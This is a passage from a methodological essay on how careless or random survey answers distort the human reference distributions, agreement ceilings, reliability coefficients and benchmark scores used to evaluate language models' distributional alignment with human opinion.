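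MACE, a later model, represents carelessness more directly. It assumes that on each item, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", which means choosing out of personal habit, regardless of the item. Each annotator has their own probability of spamming. Both methods work well for questions with one right answer, because careless people make mistakes that careful people do not share.

On moral questions, models that assume one true label per item can mistake dissenters for careless annotators. If a fifth of annotators sincerely reject the majority's answer on one in five two-option items, they match the majority 80 percent of the time. So would an annotator who agreed with the majority but guessed at random on 40 percent of items. The dissenters all differ from the majority on the same items, while the guesser's errors are scattered. But these models cannot represent shared dissent,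 so they treat both as less competent and give the dissenters less influence on every other item too.

Methods that find errors with a neural network can make the same mistake. A network tends to learn simple patterns first, so labels it still predicts badly early in training are more likely to be wrong. The usual remedy is to blend each suspect label with the network's prediction. Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, found that suspect labels in subjective data were associated with minority opinions, so a naive correction could erase those opinions. The association was weak. In a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, about 49 percent of suspect labels matched the majority, compared with 55 percent of the others.

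Jinadu and Ding's solution predicts each annotator's labels separately and has a setting for how much the network's guess counts. Higher values push more of the disagreeing labels towards the majority. By choosing the setting, researchers therefore also decide how much disagreement the corrected data will contain.

### A separate answer for each subgroup

*NUTMEG* extends MACE by giving each subgroup of annotators its own true label for each item. The subgroups might be men and women, for example, or people of different ages. The model describes how every label arises:

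1. For each item, each subgroup has one true label. Before seeing the data, the model treats all options as equally likely.
2. Each time an annotator labels an item, there is some chance that they are spamming. This chance belongs to the annotator and is the same for all items.
3. An annotator who is not spamming gives their subgroup's true label.
4. An annotator who is spamming chooses according to a personal habit, and may give the true label by accident.

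The model then infers the subgroup labels and spamming rates that best explain the observed labels. An annotator who differs from the majority but agrees with their own subgroup no longer looks incompetent. The model counts any departure from the subgroup's label as spam, whether or not the annotator was careless.

To test the model against known answers, its developers simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. Five annotators labelled each of 500 items, choosing between two labels. The developers varied the share of divisive items, on which the groups held opposite views, from 0 to 100 percent, and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25 percent.

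Simple majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two other methods recovered the majority's labels well, but did worse on the minority's labels as the share of divisive items rose. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22 percent as spam increased from 0 to 25 percent. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

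Accuracy for the minority was still lower than for the majority, mainly because there was too little data. With five annotators per item and a minority of 20 percent, about a third of items would have no minority annotator. A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with spam fixed at 10 percent and a fifth of the items divisive. With five labels per item, NUTMEG correctly identified the minority's view 92 percent of the time when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, but only 72 percent of the time when it made up 10 percent.

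That last figure is worse than it looks, because the groups agreed on four-fifths of the items. A researcher who always gave the minority the majority's label would have been right about 80 percent of the time. For a minority of 10 percent, NUTMEG did better than that only with nine or more labels per item. Researchers therefore need to recruit very small groups deliberately, whatever model they use.

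NUTMEG's estimates of disagreement also became less accurate as spam increased. It underestimated disagreement when the groups differed on nearly every item and overestimated it when they differed on very few. The second error matters more here because groups hardly differ on consensus items. Careless answers would still produce some false dissent there, although the model was designed to remove it.

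The results on real data were mixed. The developers trained classifiers to predict how people of different ages, races, genders and education levels would judge the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, labels processed with NUTMEG gave better predictions than the alternatives for every grouping except race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The developers scored the predictions against the full set of raw labels from other annotators, which presumably contained some careless answers too.

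### When a subgroup does not share one answer

NUTMEG's main assumption is that everyone in a subgroup would give the same answer if they tried. Its developers call this a simplification and accept that opinions vary within real groups. This is a serious limitation for value questions, because NUTMEG would protect the views of a dissenting subgroup but not those of people who disagree with their own subgroup. If the attentive people in one subgroup split 90, 6, 2, 1 and 1 percent on the worked question, NUTMEG would take "strongly agree" as the subgroup's answer and treat the other 10 percent of answers as spam.

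The groups also have to reflect the lines along which annotators disagree. If 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women hold an unusual view about animals, dividing annotators by gender leaves the dissenters outnumbered in both groups. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of hate-speech labels in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement well. In other work the paper cites, race mattered, as did people's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem.

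NUTMEG reports similar cases, found by reading the texts about offensiveness. Some annotators objected to vulgar language even in a compliment and others did not, but this difference did not follow the demographic groups. The paper suggests grouping annotators by their behaviour instead, but does not test this. Such grouping might help with dissenters who are scattered across demographic groups, but straight-liners who always choose the last column would also look like a group with a consistent view.

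A model that kept a full distribution for each subgroup, instead of one label, would suit a human reference distribution better. But it would still have to separate p from εc within each group, which is impossible from the labels alone.

### Evidence that does not depend on the opinion

Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which people who build machine-learning systems were "unable to distinguish minority opinions from 'noise'". Some attributed disagreement to poor work or a poor work ethic. If experienced practitioners cannot tell minority opinions from noise, any cleaning of the data may remove the people whom pluralistic alignment is meant to include.

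Keeping every answer is not the solution either. Fleisig and colleagues argue that an approach that values disagreement will get limited use unless researchers can maintain quality without discarding the disagreement. The methods they mention include adding control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, measuring how long people take, checking whether related labels are consistent, and training annotators before they start.

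Most of these checks do not depend on whether a person's opinion is popular. A man who approves of cruelty to animals can still truthfully say that he has never been to space. If he passes such checks and takes long enough to read the questions, his answer should stay, however few people share it. Majority answers from people who fail the checks should be removed, because excluding only careless people who appear to dissent would make the consensus look stronger than it is.

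According to Pew, checks for speed and straight-lining (giving the same answer to every question) miss most bogus respondents, and many attention checks confuse genuine respondents. Moral statements are poor tests of attention because someone may sincerely reject them. People have disagreed, for example, about whether being good at maths is morally relevant. Factual trap questions avoid that problem, but the people who fail them may still hold different views from those who pass.

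Tests of newer detection methods share some of these weaknesses. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) uses nine public survey datasets to evaluate a model designed to detect inattentive people without labelled examples. Most of the datasets contained attention checks. In one that did not, the researchers used domain knowledge and people's answers to unrelated questions to identify who was inattentive. If a check wrongly marks a sincere person as inattentive, a model that does the same will look more accurate than it is.

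### What to publish

Researchers should publish each question's distribution before and after exclusion, because every method of exclusion rests on assumptions that others may reject. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey about regulation, is a partial example. About 61 percent of respondents passed a demanding attention check, and the researchers repeated their main analysis with only those 8,631 people. The results hardly changed, although preferences were slightly more pronounced among attentive respondents.

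The researchers took this to mean that inattention had added noise but not systematic bias. In a reference distribution, however, weaker preferences are a bias. Reporting that the results were "substantively unchanged" is therefore not enough, and readers need both sets of percentages.

Researchers should state how many people failed each check, what age, education and background those people reported, and whether these details could be false. They should set the rule for excluding people before looking at the opinions, so that those opinions cannot influence it. If they reweight the remaining sample, they should say which characteristics they used.

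The excluded people's answers are also worth publishing, broken down by question, along with each check's wording and number of options. Other researchers could then see whether those answers were spread evenly or concentrated in one answer column, subtract the noise under their own assumptions, and calculate how much the missing opinions might change the result.

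## Setting the agreement ceiling

No model can match every human answer, because people disagree with each other and sometimes give inconsistent answers themselves. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with an agreement ceiling, which is their estimate of the highest agreement with human answers a model could reach. They usually calculate it from how well people agree with each other, or from how often the same people give the same answer when asked again. A model that matches 70 percent of answers looks mediocre against a ceiling of 100 percent but excellent against one of 72 percent.

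Careless answers considerably lower the ceiling when a model has to match individual answers, but hardly change it when the model has to match average ratings in a large sample. When the model has to match whole distributions, the usual way of calculating the ceiling does not detect careless answers.

### Matching individual answers

If the ceiling is the rate at which two people agree, a careless answer from either person can create a false disagreement. This is why agreement on the question in the worked example fell from 81 to 70 percent.

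For ratings of many items, researchers often ask instead whether two people give high ratings to the same items. The covariance between two raters measures how far their ratings rise and fall together. Careless answers do not depend on the item, so they add nothing to the covariance. If a share ε of answers is careless, both raters are attentive in (1 − ε)² of pairs, and the average covariance shrinks to that fraction of its attentive value. When a tenth of the answers are careless, it falls to 81 percent. This applies to straight-liners too, because someone who always picks the same column gives ratings that do not vary.

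The correlation also depends on how widely the ratings vary. Suppose half the items get the same answers as the worked question and the other half get the mirror image. Two attentive people's ratings would then correlate at 0.90. If a tenth of the answers were random, the correlation would be 0.77.

Careless answers lower a model's agreement with people less than they lower people's agreement with each other, because only the human half of each model-human pair can be careless. If a model agrees with attentive people at rate M, its observed agreement is (1 − ε)M + ε/K. On the worked question, a model that agreed with attentive people about 75 percent of the time, 6 points less than they agree with each other, would have an observed agreement of 70 percent and so appear to have reached the human ceiling. A model that drew its answers from the attentive distribution would score 108 percent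 of that ceiling.

Agreement between two people is not a true upper limit on a model's score, even when the data are clean. A model that always chose "strongly agree" would reproduce none of the dissent, yet it would match 90 percent of the attentive answers to the worked question, which is 111 percent of the rate at which attentive people agree with each other. If a tenth of the answers were careless, that figure would rise to 119 percent.

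### Dividing by people's own consistency

A model that simulates a particular person needs a ceiling based on how consistently that person repeats their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults using two-hour interviews and survey answers. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, simulations using both sources matched the person's answer 72.8 percent of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated their answers 79.5 percent of the time.

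Park and colleagues report the two figures side by side. Dividing the simulations' accuracy by the ceiling gives 92 percent, which puts the simulations close to the ceiling. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also describes simulations built from interviews this way. But the 92 percent should be compared with 75 percent rather than with zero, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, was right 59.3 percent of the time, or 75 percent of the ceiling.

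Careless answers can push such a ratio above 100 percent. If opinions are stable and a tenth of the answers to five-option questions are random, a simulation that predicts every attentive opinion correctly would match 92 percent of the recorded answers, made up of all the attentive ones and a fifth of the random ones. People would repeat their own answers 85 percent of the time if their lapses in the two surveys were independent, so the simulation would score 92/85, or 108 percent. It could get 8 percent of the attentive opinions wrong and still score 100 percent.

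If the same people answered at random on both occasions, consistency would be 92 percent, and a simulation that reproduced everyone's real opinions would score 100. If they were instead straight-liners spread evenly across the columns, everyone would repeat every answer, so the ceiling would be 100 percent and the same simulation would score only 92.

Repeat consistency is also too low a ceiling when people honestly waver between answers. On a two-option question, someone who gives their usual answer 88 percent of the time gives the same answer twice only 79 percent of the time. A simulation that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88 percent of the time. If all the questions in the study by Park and colleagues had two options and everyone wavered equally, the ceiling would be about 88 percent instead of 79.5, and the simulations would score 82 percent instead of 92. Some questions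 had more options, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The standard way to correct a correlation for this problem, devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman, is to divide it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. On questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between simulations and participants, which rose to 0.74 after they corrected for the inconsistency of both. The correction treats random lapses and changes of mind alike, and it cannot correct for straight-lining, which makes people look more reliable.

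The agreement ceiling also depends on the time between the two surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measures how reliably a simulated person repeats an answer, then divides this by the human retest correlation. In one dataset, most people answered again after ten days, while for another, the retest figures came from a panel with a two-year gap. The paper acknowledges that real changes of opinion lower the human correlation.

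Some researchers take the ceiling from other studies. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the consistency of synthetic respondents with a pooled figure of 0.78 from published human retests. A figure taken from other studies depends on how carefully people answered in them, and the people in the sample the model has to match may have answered more or less carefully.

### Matching average ratings

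Averages over many people are much less sensitive to carelessness. If the share of careless answers and their mean are the same for every item, all the averages move towards that mean but keep their order, and their correlation with the averages from attentive people is exactly 1.

Sampling error lowers the correlation in practice, but this effect shrinks quickly as the sample grows. In the example where careless answers lowered the correlation between two people's ratings from 0.90 to 0.77, they would lower the correlation between the average ratings of two groups of ten only from 0.99 to 0.97. It would therefore be almost impossible to tell from a ceiling based on averages that a tenth of the answers were random.

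Researchers often calculate such a ceiling by splitting the human sample in half at random and correlating the two sets of averages. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this 1,000 times and found a correlation of 0.98 between the halves' average answers. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the ceiling for comparing societies' average ratings was 0.90. About a fifth of the variance between societies in those averages came from which respondents happened to be selected. Splitting the sample reveals this sampling error, but not a bias that both halves share.

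A high correlation can also hide errors in the averages. On the worked question, a model that gave the attentive mean of 1.17 would appear wrong by 0.18 points. If carelessness varies between questions, even their ranking by popularity can change. Suppose 15 percent of answers to the worked question are random, but only 5 percent are random for a slightly less popular statement with an attentive mean of 1.25. The observed means are then 1.44 and 1.34, so the more popular statement appears less popular.

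When the human averages are noisy, a model can correlate with them better than another group of people does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* ranked questions on several quantities, including one concerning ideology. For that quantity, two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35, while a model trained on data from 2024 correlated at 0.47 with a half-sample, or 134 percent of the human figure.

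According to the paper, a model's prediction has no sampling noise. Noise therefore lowers the correlation between two human half-samples more than the correlation between one half-sample and a model. A noise-free prediction could reach a correlation of about 0.59, the square root of the 0.35 correlation between the halves. The model scored 79 percent of that, which is respectable but not better than human.

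### Matching distributions

Random halves also serve as the standard for more detailed comparisons. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* compares two groups of respondents of the same size to measure how closely human samples match. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) takes ten subgroups of respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and splits each in half. It uses the similarity of the halves as an upper limit on how well a model can reproduce the correlations between questions.

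Split-half checks measure sampling error, but they cannot detect careless answers. A random split puts about the same share of careless respondents in each half, so the halves give similar results even though both differ from what attentive respondents think.

The size of the problem can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. The distance between the observed and attentive distributions is ε times the distance between the careless and attentive ones. In the worked question, that is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Two random halves of 1,000 people each would typically differ by only about 0.02.

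With 10,000 people in each half, the two halves would typically differ by less than 0.01, but each would still be about 0.07 from the distribution of attentive answers. A model that reproduced that distribution exactly would differ from either half far more than the halves differ from each other, so it would appear to fall short of the ceiling.

The Holocaust poll described earlier would have passed such a check. If YouGov had randomly split its respondents under 30 into two halves, about 20 percent of each half would have agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The problem emerged only when Pew put the question to people recruited differently.

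A researcher without a second sample can still split the people who passed independent attention checks into random halves. The difference between those halves shows the sampling error among more attentive people. Comparing everyone's answers with those of the people who passed shows how much excluding the rest changed the distribution. Neither comparison detects careless people who passed the checks by luck.

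### High reliability is not proof of clean data

A high reliability coefficient does not rule out widespread carelessness. The best-known coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, measures how strongly people's answers to a set of questions correlate. It is about 0 if the answers are unrelated and approaches 1 if people who score high on one question also score high on the others.

Careless respondents alone can create this pattern. Suppose a tenth of respondents tick at random throughout, and two statements attract the same answers as the worked question, but an attentive person's answer to one says nothing about their answer to the other. Nearly all attentive people score 1 on both statements, while careless people average 3 on both. That difference produces a correlation of 0.36 between the statements. Ten such statements would have an alpha of 0.85, although they measure nothing in common except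 carelessness.

The table gives the correlation between two such statements and the alpha for ten of them. Every figure would be zero if everyone were attentive.

| How the careless tenth answer | Correlation, same wording direction | Correlation, one statement reverse-worded and rescored | Alpha for ten statements, same wording direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Same column throughout, columns equally popular | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

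Straight-lining raises the correlation further because each careless person gives the same answer twice. Reverse wording removes much of that increase, since choosing the same column then counts as giving opposite opinions. It does not help with random answers to one-sided questions, which average 3 whichever way the statement is worded.

These figures assume that the same people are careless throughout. If careless answers occurred independently on each question, they would create no correlation between unrelated statements and would weaken any real correlation.

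Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, found that careless answers could raise or lower alpha in health questionnaires from more than 33,000 Hong Kong adolescents. They estimated that 1.5 to 11 percent of responses were random and 4 to 8 percent came from straight-lining. On two questions about physical functioning, about 80 percent of pupils chose the top answer. Alpha for these questions was 0.67, and it fell after allowing for careless answers. The mental health scale, which had one positively and one negatively worded question, had an alpha of only 0.33, which might have been as high as 0.66 without careless answers.

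Straight-liners also had high alphas in the Norwegian survey of social media use. Skogen and colleagues flagged 177 of 3,285 pupils (5.4 percent) as straight-liners. Across six topics, alpha ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 for them and from 0.64 to 0.87 for the rest. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers selected straight-liners for repeating answers, but a reader who saw only the alphas would think the straight-liners' data were better.

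Screening can raise or lower reliability. In the Turkish study of sustainable development by Ertuna and colleagues, removing the 126 students who had failed the attention check raised alpha for the full 36-item scale from 0.891 to 0.918.

| Part of the scale | Reverse-worded items | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 of 13 | 0.697 | 0.770 |
| Environment | 3 of 14 | 0.784 | 0.843 |
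| Society | 0 of 9 | 0.843 | 0.838 |

After screening, reliability improved only where some items were reverse-worded. The tiny fall on the society items could easily be chance, but the lack of improvement fits the explanation that careless students mostly agreed with everything. Before screening, the society items had the highest alpha of the three parts, and 11 percent of the students who answered them had failed the check.

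Careless answers can also make different traits look alike. Kam gave 436 students in Shanghai a questionnaire designed to measure six personality traits. When the analysis included everyone, honesty did not emerge as a separate trait, and the careless respondents raised the correlations between traits that should have been distinct.

Careless responding can also create spurious correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour on other tasks. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, studied 779 people recruited online who took psychiatric questionnaires and performed one of two cognitive tasks. Careless answers make people look ill, so if the same people are careless on the task, poor performance appears to go with psychiatric symptoms. Excluding people whose survey answers looked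 careless removed the false correlations, while excluding people for poor task performance worked less well. They also found that larger samples made false positives more common, because even a spurious correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample.

*Careless Responding*, a 2024 paper in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, suggests that the problem is widespread. It reanalysed data from three high-profile articles with rigorous participant screening. Without that screening, many of the published effects would have been larger, sometimes dramatically. The paper also reviewed studies with paid online samples in two prominent psychology journals and found that most did little or no screening.

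These findings show that careless answers can create false effects as well as hide real ones, contrary to the common belief that they only hide them. A high alpha or a strong correlation between moral questions therefore cannot show that a human reference distribution is free of careless answers, especially if nearly everyone agrees and all the statements are worded in the same direction.

### When models agree with people more than the crowd does

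A model can easily exceed a human baseline set by paid online workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes or gun control. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, all doctoral students, followed the same written instructions. Each crowd worker classified 20 texts from one study, including 10 chosen because the models disagreed about them.

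The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a different coefficient from Cronbach's. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The models averaged 0.329 with the three researchers, and the crowd workers averaged 0.199. The gap, calculated from unrounded averages, was 0.129, with a 95 percent interval from 0.033 to 0.226. The models scored higher in 11 of the 14 studies. If the crowd's figure were the ceiling, the models would be at 165 percent of it.

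Straight-lining explained little of the gap. Three workers had answered "yes" to all 20 texts or "no" to all 20, and dropping them reduced the gap only to 0.120. The models' figure would still have been 157 percent of the crowd's.

However, Nakamura and colleagues had already screened the sample. They accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent on earlier tasks and removed anyone who failed an attention or bot check. The small change shows that few obvious straight-liners remained, but we can infer little from it about how cleaning would affect an unscreened crowd. The test would also have missed workers who answered at random.

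Random answers alone are unlikely to explain the remaining gap. If attentive crowd workers were as good as the models, roughly 40 percent of the crowd's answers would have to be random to lower alpha from 0.329 to 0.199. Confusion probably accounts for part of the gap. Clearer instructions would not help workers who ignored them, but when the researchers gave clearer instructions for one task to a separate group, its members disagreed with each other significantly less than workers given the original version.

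The models could also reach the ceiling set by the three researchers, who presumably answered carefully. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed least, their average alpha with each other was 0.28, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. In the other seven studies, the researchers averaged 0.61 and the same models scored between 0.47 and 0.64.

The ceilings are low partly because of the coefficient itself, Krippendorff's alpha. In four studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, and the researchers agreed on more than 85 percent of labels, but alpha was below 0.45. In a survey made up entirely of consensus items, each with the same split of answers as the worked question, alpha would be about zero even among attentive people, because any two answers would match 81 percent of the time whether or not they were about the same statement.

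Unclear instructions also lowered the ceiling. With rewritten instructions, the researchers' agreement with each other on the task rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64, close to the new ceiling, while two weaker models did worse. A score of 0.30 would have been above the old human ceiling but would be less than half of the new one.

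## Scoring and training a model on a spread that contains careless answers

A model that perfectly reproduced the opinions of attentive respondents would still differ from survey results that include careless answers. A less accurate model can score better if its errors resemble those answers. How much this matters depends on how researchers measure the difference between the model and the survey, and on where the careless answers fall.

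### Three measures of distance

A distributional alignment score reduces the difference between two sets of answer shares to one number. Suppose that, on a question with three options, 80 percent of people agree, 20 percent are neutral and nobody disagrees. Model A's shares are 70, 30 and 0 percent, and Model B's are 70, 20 and 10 percent. Compared with the human shares, both models have 10 points less on "agree", but those points go to "neutral" in Model A and to "disagree" in Model B.

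Total variation distance depends on how many answers would have to move but not on how far, so both models get 0.10. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, multiplies each share by the number of steps it moves along the scale, which gives 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are from their average. It multiplies each option's share by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the option's average share, adds up these products for each distribution, and takes the mean of the two sums. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 to 1, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The measure is very sensitive to options that have answers in one distribution but none in the other.

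| | Total variation | Earth mover's | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (70, 30, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B (70, 20, 10) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

### Why a flatter model can win

Suppose the careless answers are spread evenly, and a model mixes the attentive distribution with a uniform share λ, so that its answers are (1 − λ)p + λu. The observed answers are (1 − ε)p + εu. Subtracting one from the other leaves (λ − ε)(u − p) for each option, and therefore

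TVD(model, observed) = |λ − ε| × TVD(p, u)

A model that matches attentive opinion exactly has λ = 0, but every model with λ between 0 and 2ε is closer to the survey. In the worked question, where a tenth of the answers are careless, the exact model is 0.07 away from the survey and a model flattened by 15 percent is only 0.035 away. A model flattened by 10 percent matches the survey perfectly, even though it gives "strongly disagree" nearly three times as often as attentive people do.

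The same formula holds for earth mover's distance if the distance between p and u is also an earth mover's distance. The exact model's distance is then 0.18, and the distance for the model flattened by 15 percent is 0.09. Jensen–Shannon distance does not follow the formula, but in this example it favours flat models even more. A model flattened by 20 percent ties with the exact model on total variation but has a lower Jensen–Shannon distance, 0.08 compared with 0.10.

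The result can change if the careless answers are not spread evenly. The table gives the total variation distance between several models and the answers to the worked question when one tenth of those answers are careless.

| Model | From attentive answers | Careless answers spread evenly | All on the midpoint | All on "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 0 | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
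| Flattened by 15 percent | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.086 | 0.115 |
| Flattened by 30 percent | 0.210 | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.220 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.090 |

Random responding reverses the ranking of the last two models. The model that always gives the majority answer is much closer to the opinions of attentive respondents than the model flattened by 30 percent, but it looks worse when compared with the full survey. Straight-liners who always choose the midpoint also reverse the ranking, but those who agree with everything do not.

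Language models' answers can be spread much more evenly than this. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey about matters such as employment and health insurance. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the answers from models that had only been pretrained were nearly uniform on every question. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census data than to a uniform distribution. Random answers in a survey would move its results closer to those of such a model, even though the model's answers reflect almost nothing about the population.

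### What this does to SimBench scores

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test how well language models predict the answers of groups of people. It covers moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 test cases about everyone in a dataset, and another has 6,343 about particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

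The score measures improvement over a uniform guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. If the careless answers are spread evenly, the exact model's distance from the human data is ε × TVD(p, u), and the uniform guess's distance is (1 − ε) × TVD(p, u). Whatever the question, the exact model therefore scores 100 × (1 − ε/(1 − ε)). Its score is 88.9 if a tenth of the answers are careless and 75 if a fifth are. If a tenth are careless, the model flattened by 15 percent would score 94.4.

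This formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance from uniform across the whole dataset. If ε is the same for every question, the exact model's average score is still 88.9 or 75, but it loses more points on questions where people agree than on questions where they are divided. In the first part of the benchmark, the average distance of human answers from uniform is 0.335. In a dataset with that average, if a tenth of the answers were careless, the exact model would score 79 on the worked question and lose nothing on a question where attentive opinion was evenly split.

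Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of the 45 models tested, at 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. Careless answers cannot explain most of these shortfalls, because 37 percent of the answers would have to be random for an exact model to score only 40.8.

Careless answers could still hide a fair amount of a model's accuracy. Measuring a model against the attentive answers instead of the observed ones changes its distance by at most ε × TVD(p, u). If a tenth of the answers in every dataset were random, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against attentive people would be between 37 and 57. It would be near the top of that range only if the model's errors were mostly in the opposite direction to the noise.

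Even the best models often scored below zero on tests of Machiavellian traits, belief in conspiracies and taste in jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to imitate unpleasant or unusual views. Careless answers may also contribute to the low scores, since they inflate reported belief in conspiracies. But they could push an exact model below zero only if they made up more than half of the data.

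### Consensus questions and instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 13 base models, which only continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests as assistants. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means every option is equally popular, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divided questions.

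They attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning. It helps models follow the task, which they estimated added 6.46 points, but it also concentrates the models' answers on fewer options, which took away 1.74 points.

Careless answers spread evenly across the options are unlikely to have created the benefit of tuning on consensus questions. They pull the human distribution towards uniform, which worsens the score of a model that concentrates on one answer, as it did for the model that always chose "strongly agree". If the datasets contain such answers, the true benefit is probably larger than 40 points. Straight-liners who mostly chose the popular answer would have the opposite effect.

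On the most divided questions, careless answers could exaggerate the harm, but probably not by much, because attentive answers are already close to uniform. For example, if attentive opinion splits 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent and a tenth of people answer at random, any model's distance changes by at most 0.015. In a dataset with the average baseline, that changes each model's score by at most 4.5 points and the gap between two models by at most 9 points.

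Careless answers also make people look more divided on each question than they are. The question in the worked example has a normalized entropy of 0.27 among attentive people and 0.42 in the observed data. But nearly half of all answers would have to be random to raise it to 0.8, so the questions on which tuning did harm are probably not ones on which people mostly agree. The entropy at which tuning stops helping is less certain. Removing random answers would raise it by improving the tuned models' relative scores, but would also lower it by reducing the measured entropy of each question.

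Nobody has tested these calculations on the benchmark's data. Eight of its 20 datasets used representative sampling, while others came from paid online workers or online volunteers, so the share of careless answers probably varies a good deal between datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that opt-in and crowdsourced data may have larger margins of error, but careless answers would also add bias.

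### Asking for proportions instead of sampling

How researchers question a model can matter more than any plausible amount of careless answering. Dillion and colleagues compared several ways of getting a model's distribution of ratings for 144 moral scenarios, which 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The usual method, repeated sampling, was to ask the model for a rating 500 times and count the answers. Models tend to repeat the same answer, so this distribution is much too narrow. The alternative was to ask the model once what proportion of human participants would choose each rating.

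For GPT-5, asking for proportions halved the total variation distance from the human answers, from 0.54 to 0.27. Earth mover's distance fell from 1.10 to 0.61 and Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.49 to 0.24. Weaker models performed worse on this task. Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and GPT-3.5 did better when the researchers asked for a mean and a standard deviation and built the distribution from those.

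Some of the improvement could also come from a change of subject, because repeated sampling asked the model for its own rating while the proportions prompt asked about people. Dillion and colleagues' second test largely removes this doubt. It used 36 questions on family values from a survey of 32 countries, and the sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly chosen participant. Asking for proportions still reduced GPT-4.1's distance from the pooled answers from 0.52 to 0.13.

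Careless answers might have contributed to the improvement on the moral scenarios, because they make narrow distributions score worse. The participants had passed a check for bots, but that would not stop a person from clicking at random. But if a tenth of the ratings were random, they could account for at most 0.18 of the 0.27 improvement. The family values survey required probability samples, which usually contain fewer bogus respondents, and the improvement there was larger, so most of it must come from the method.

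Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, also found that models describe a group's distribution of opinion more accurately than they simulate it. A model can therefore describe roughly how people disagree without showing that disagreement in its own answers.

### Do models look more extreme than people?

Dillion and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues which found that language models make more extreme moral ratings than people do. Careless answers could produce some of this difference. Random ratings on a scale from −4 to 4 average zero, so if a fraction ε of the ratings are random, the observed average is (1 − ε) times the average among attentive people. If a tenth of the ratings are random, an act that attentive people rate at −3.5 gets an observed average of −3.15. A model that correctly answered −3.5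 would look too harsh, and a model that rated good acts correctly would look too generous for the same reason.

Correlations between averages fail to detect this kind of shrinkage, as they did in the calculations for the agreement ceiling. A test for overall bias may not detect it either, because the errors on good and bad acts cancel out. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the human averages and showed no significant overall bias, but the ratings could still have been too extreme in both directions.

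However, if a tenth of the ratings are random, they can move an average by at most 0.4 points on this scale. The typical error was about 1 point for GPT-5 (a mean squared error of 1.00) and about 1.4 points for GPT-3.5. Even if attentive people had rated every scenario at one end of the scale, a quarter of the answers would have to be random to give an otherwise perfect model an error of 1 point. Compressed human averages may therefore explain part of the models' apparent extremity, but the models must also have made errors of their own.

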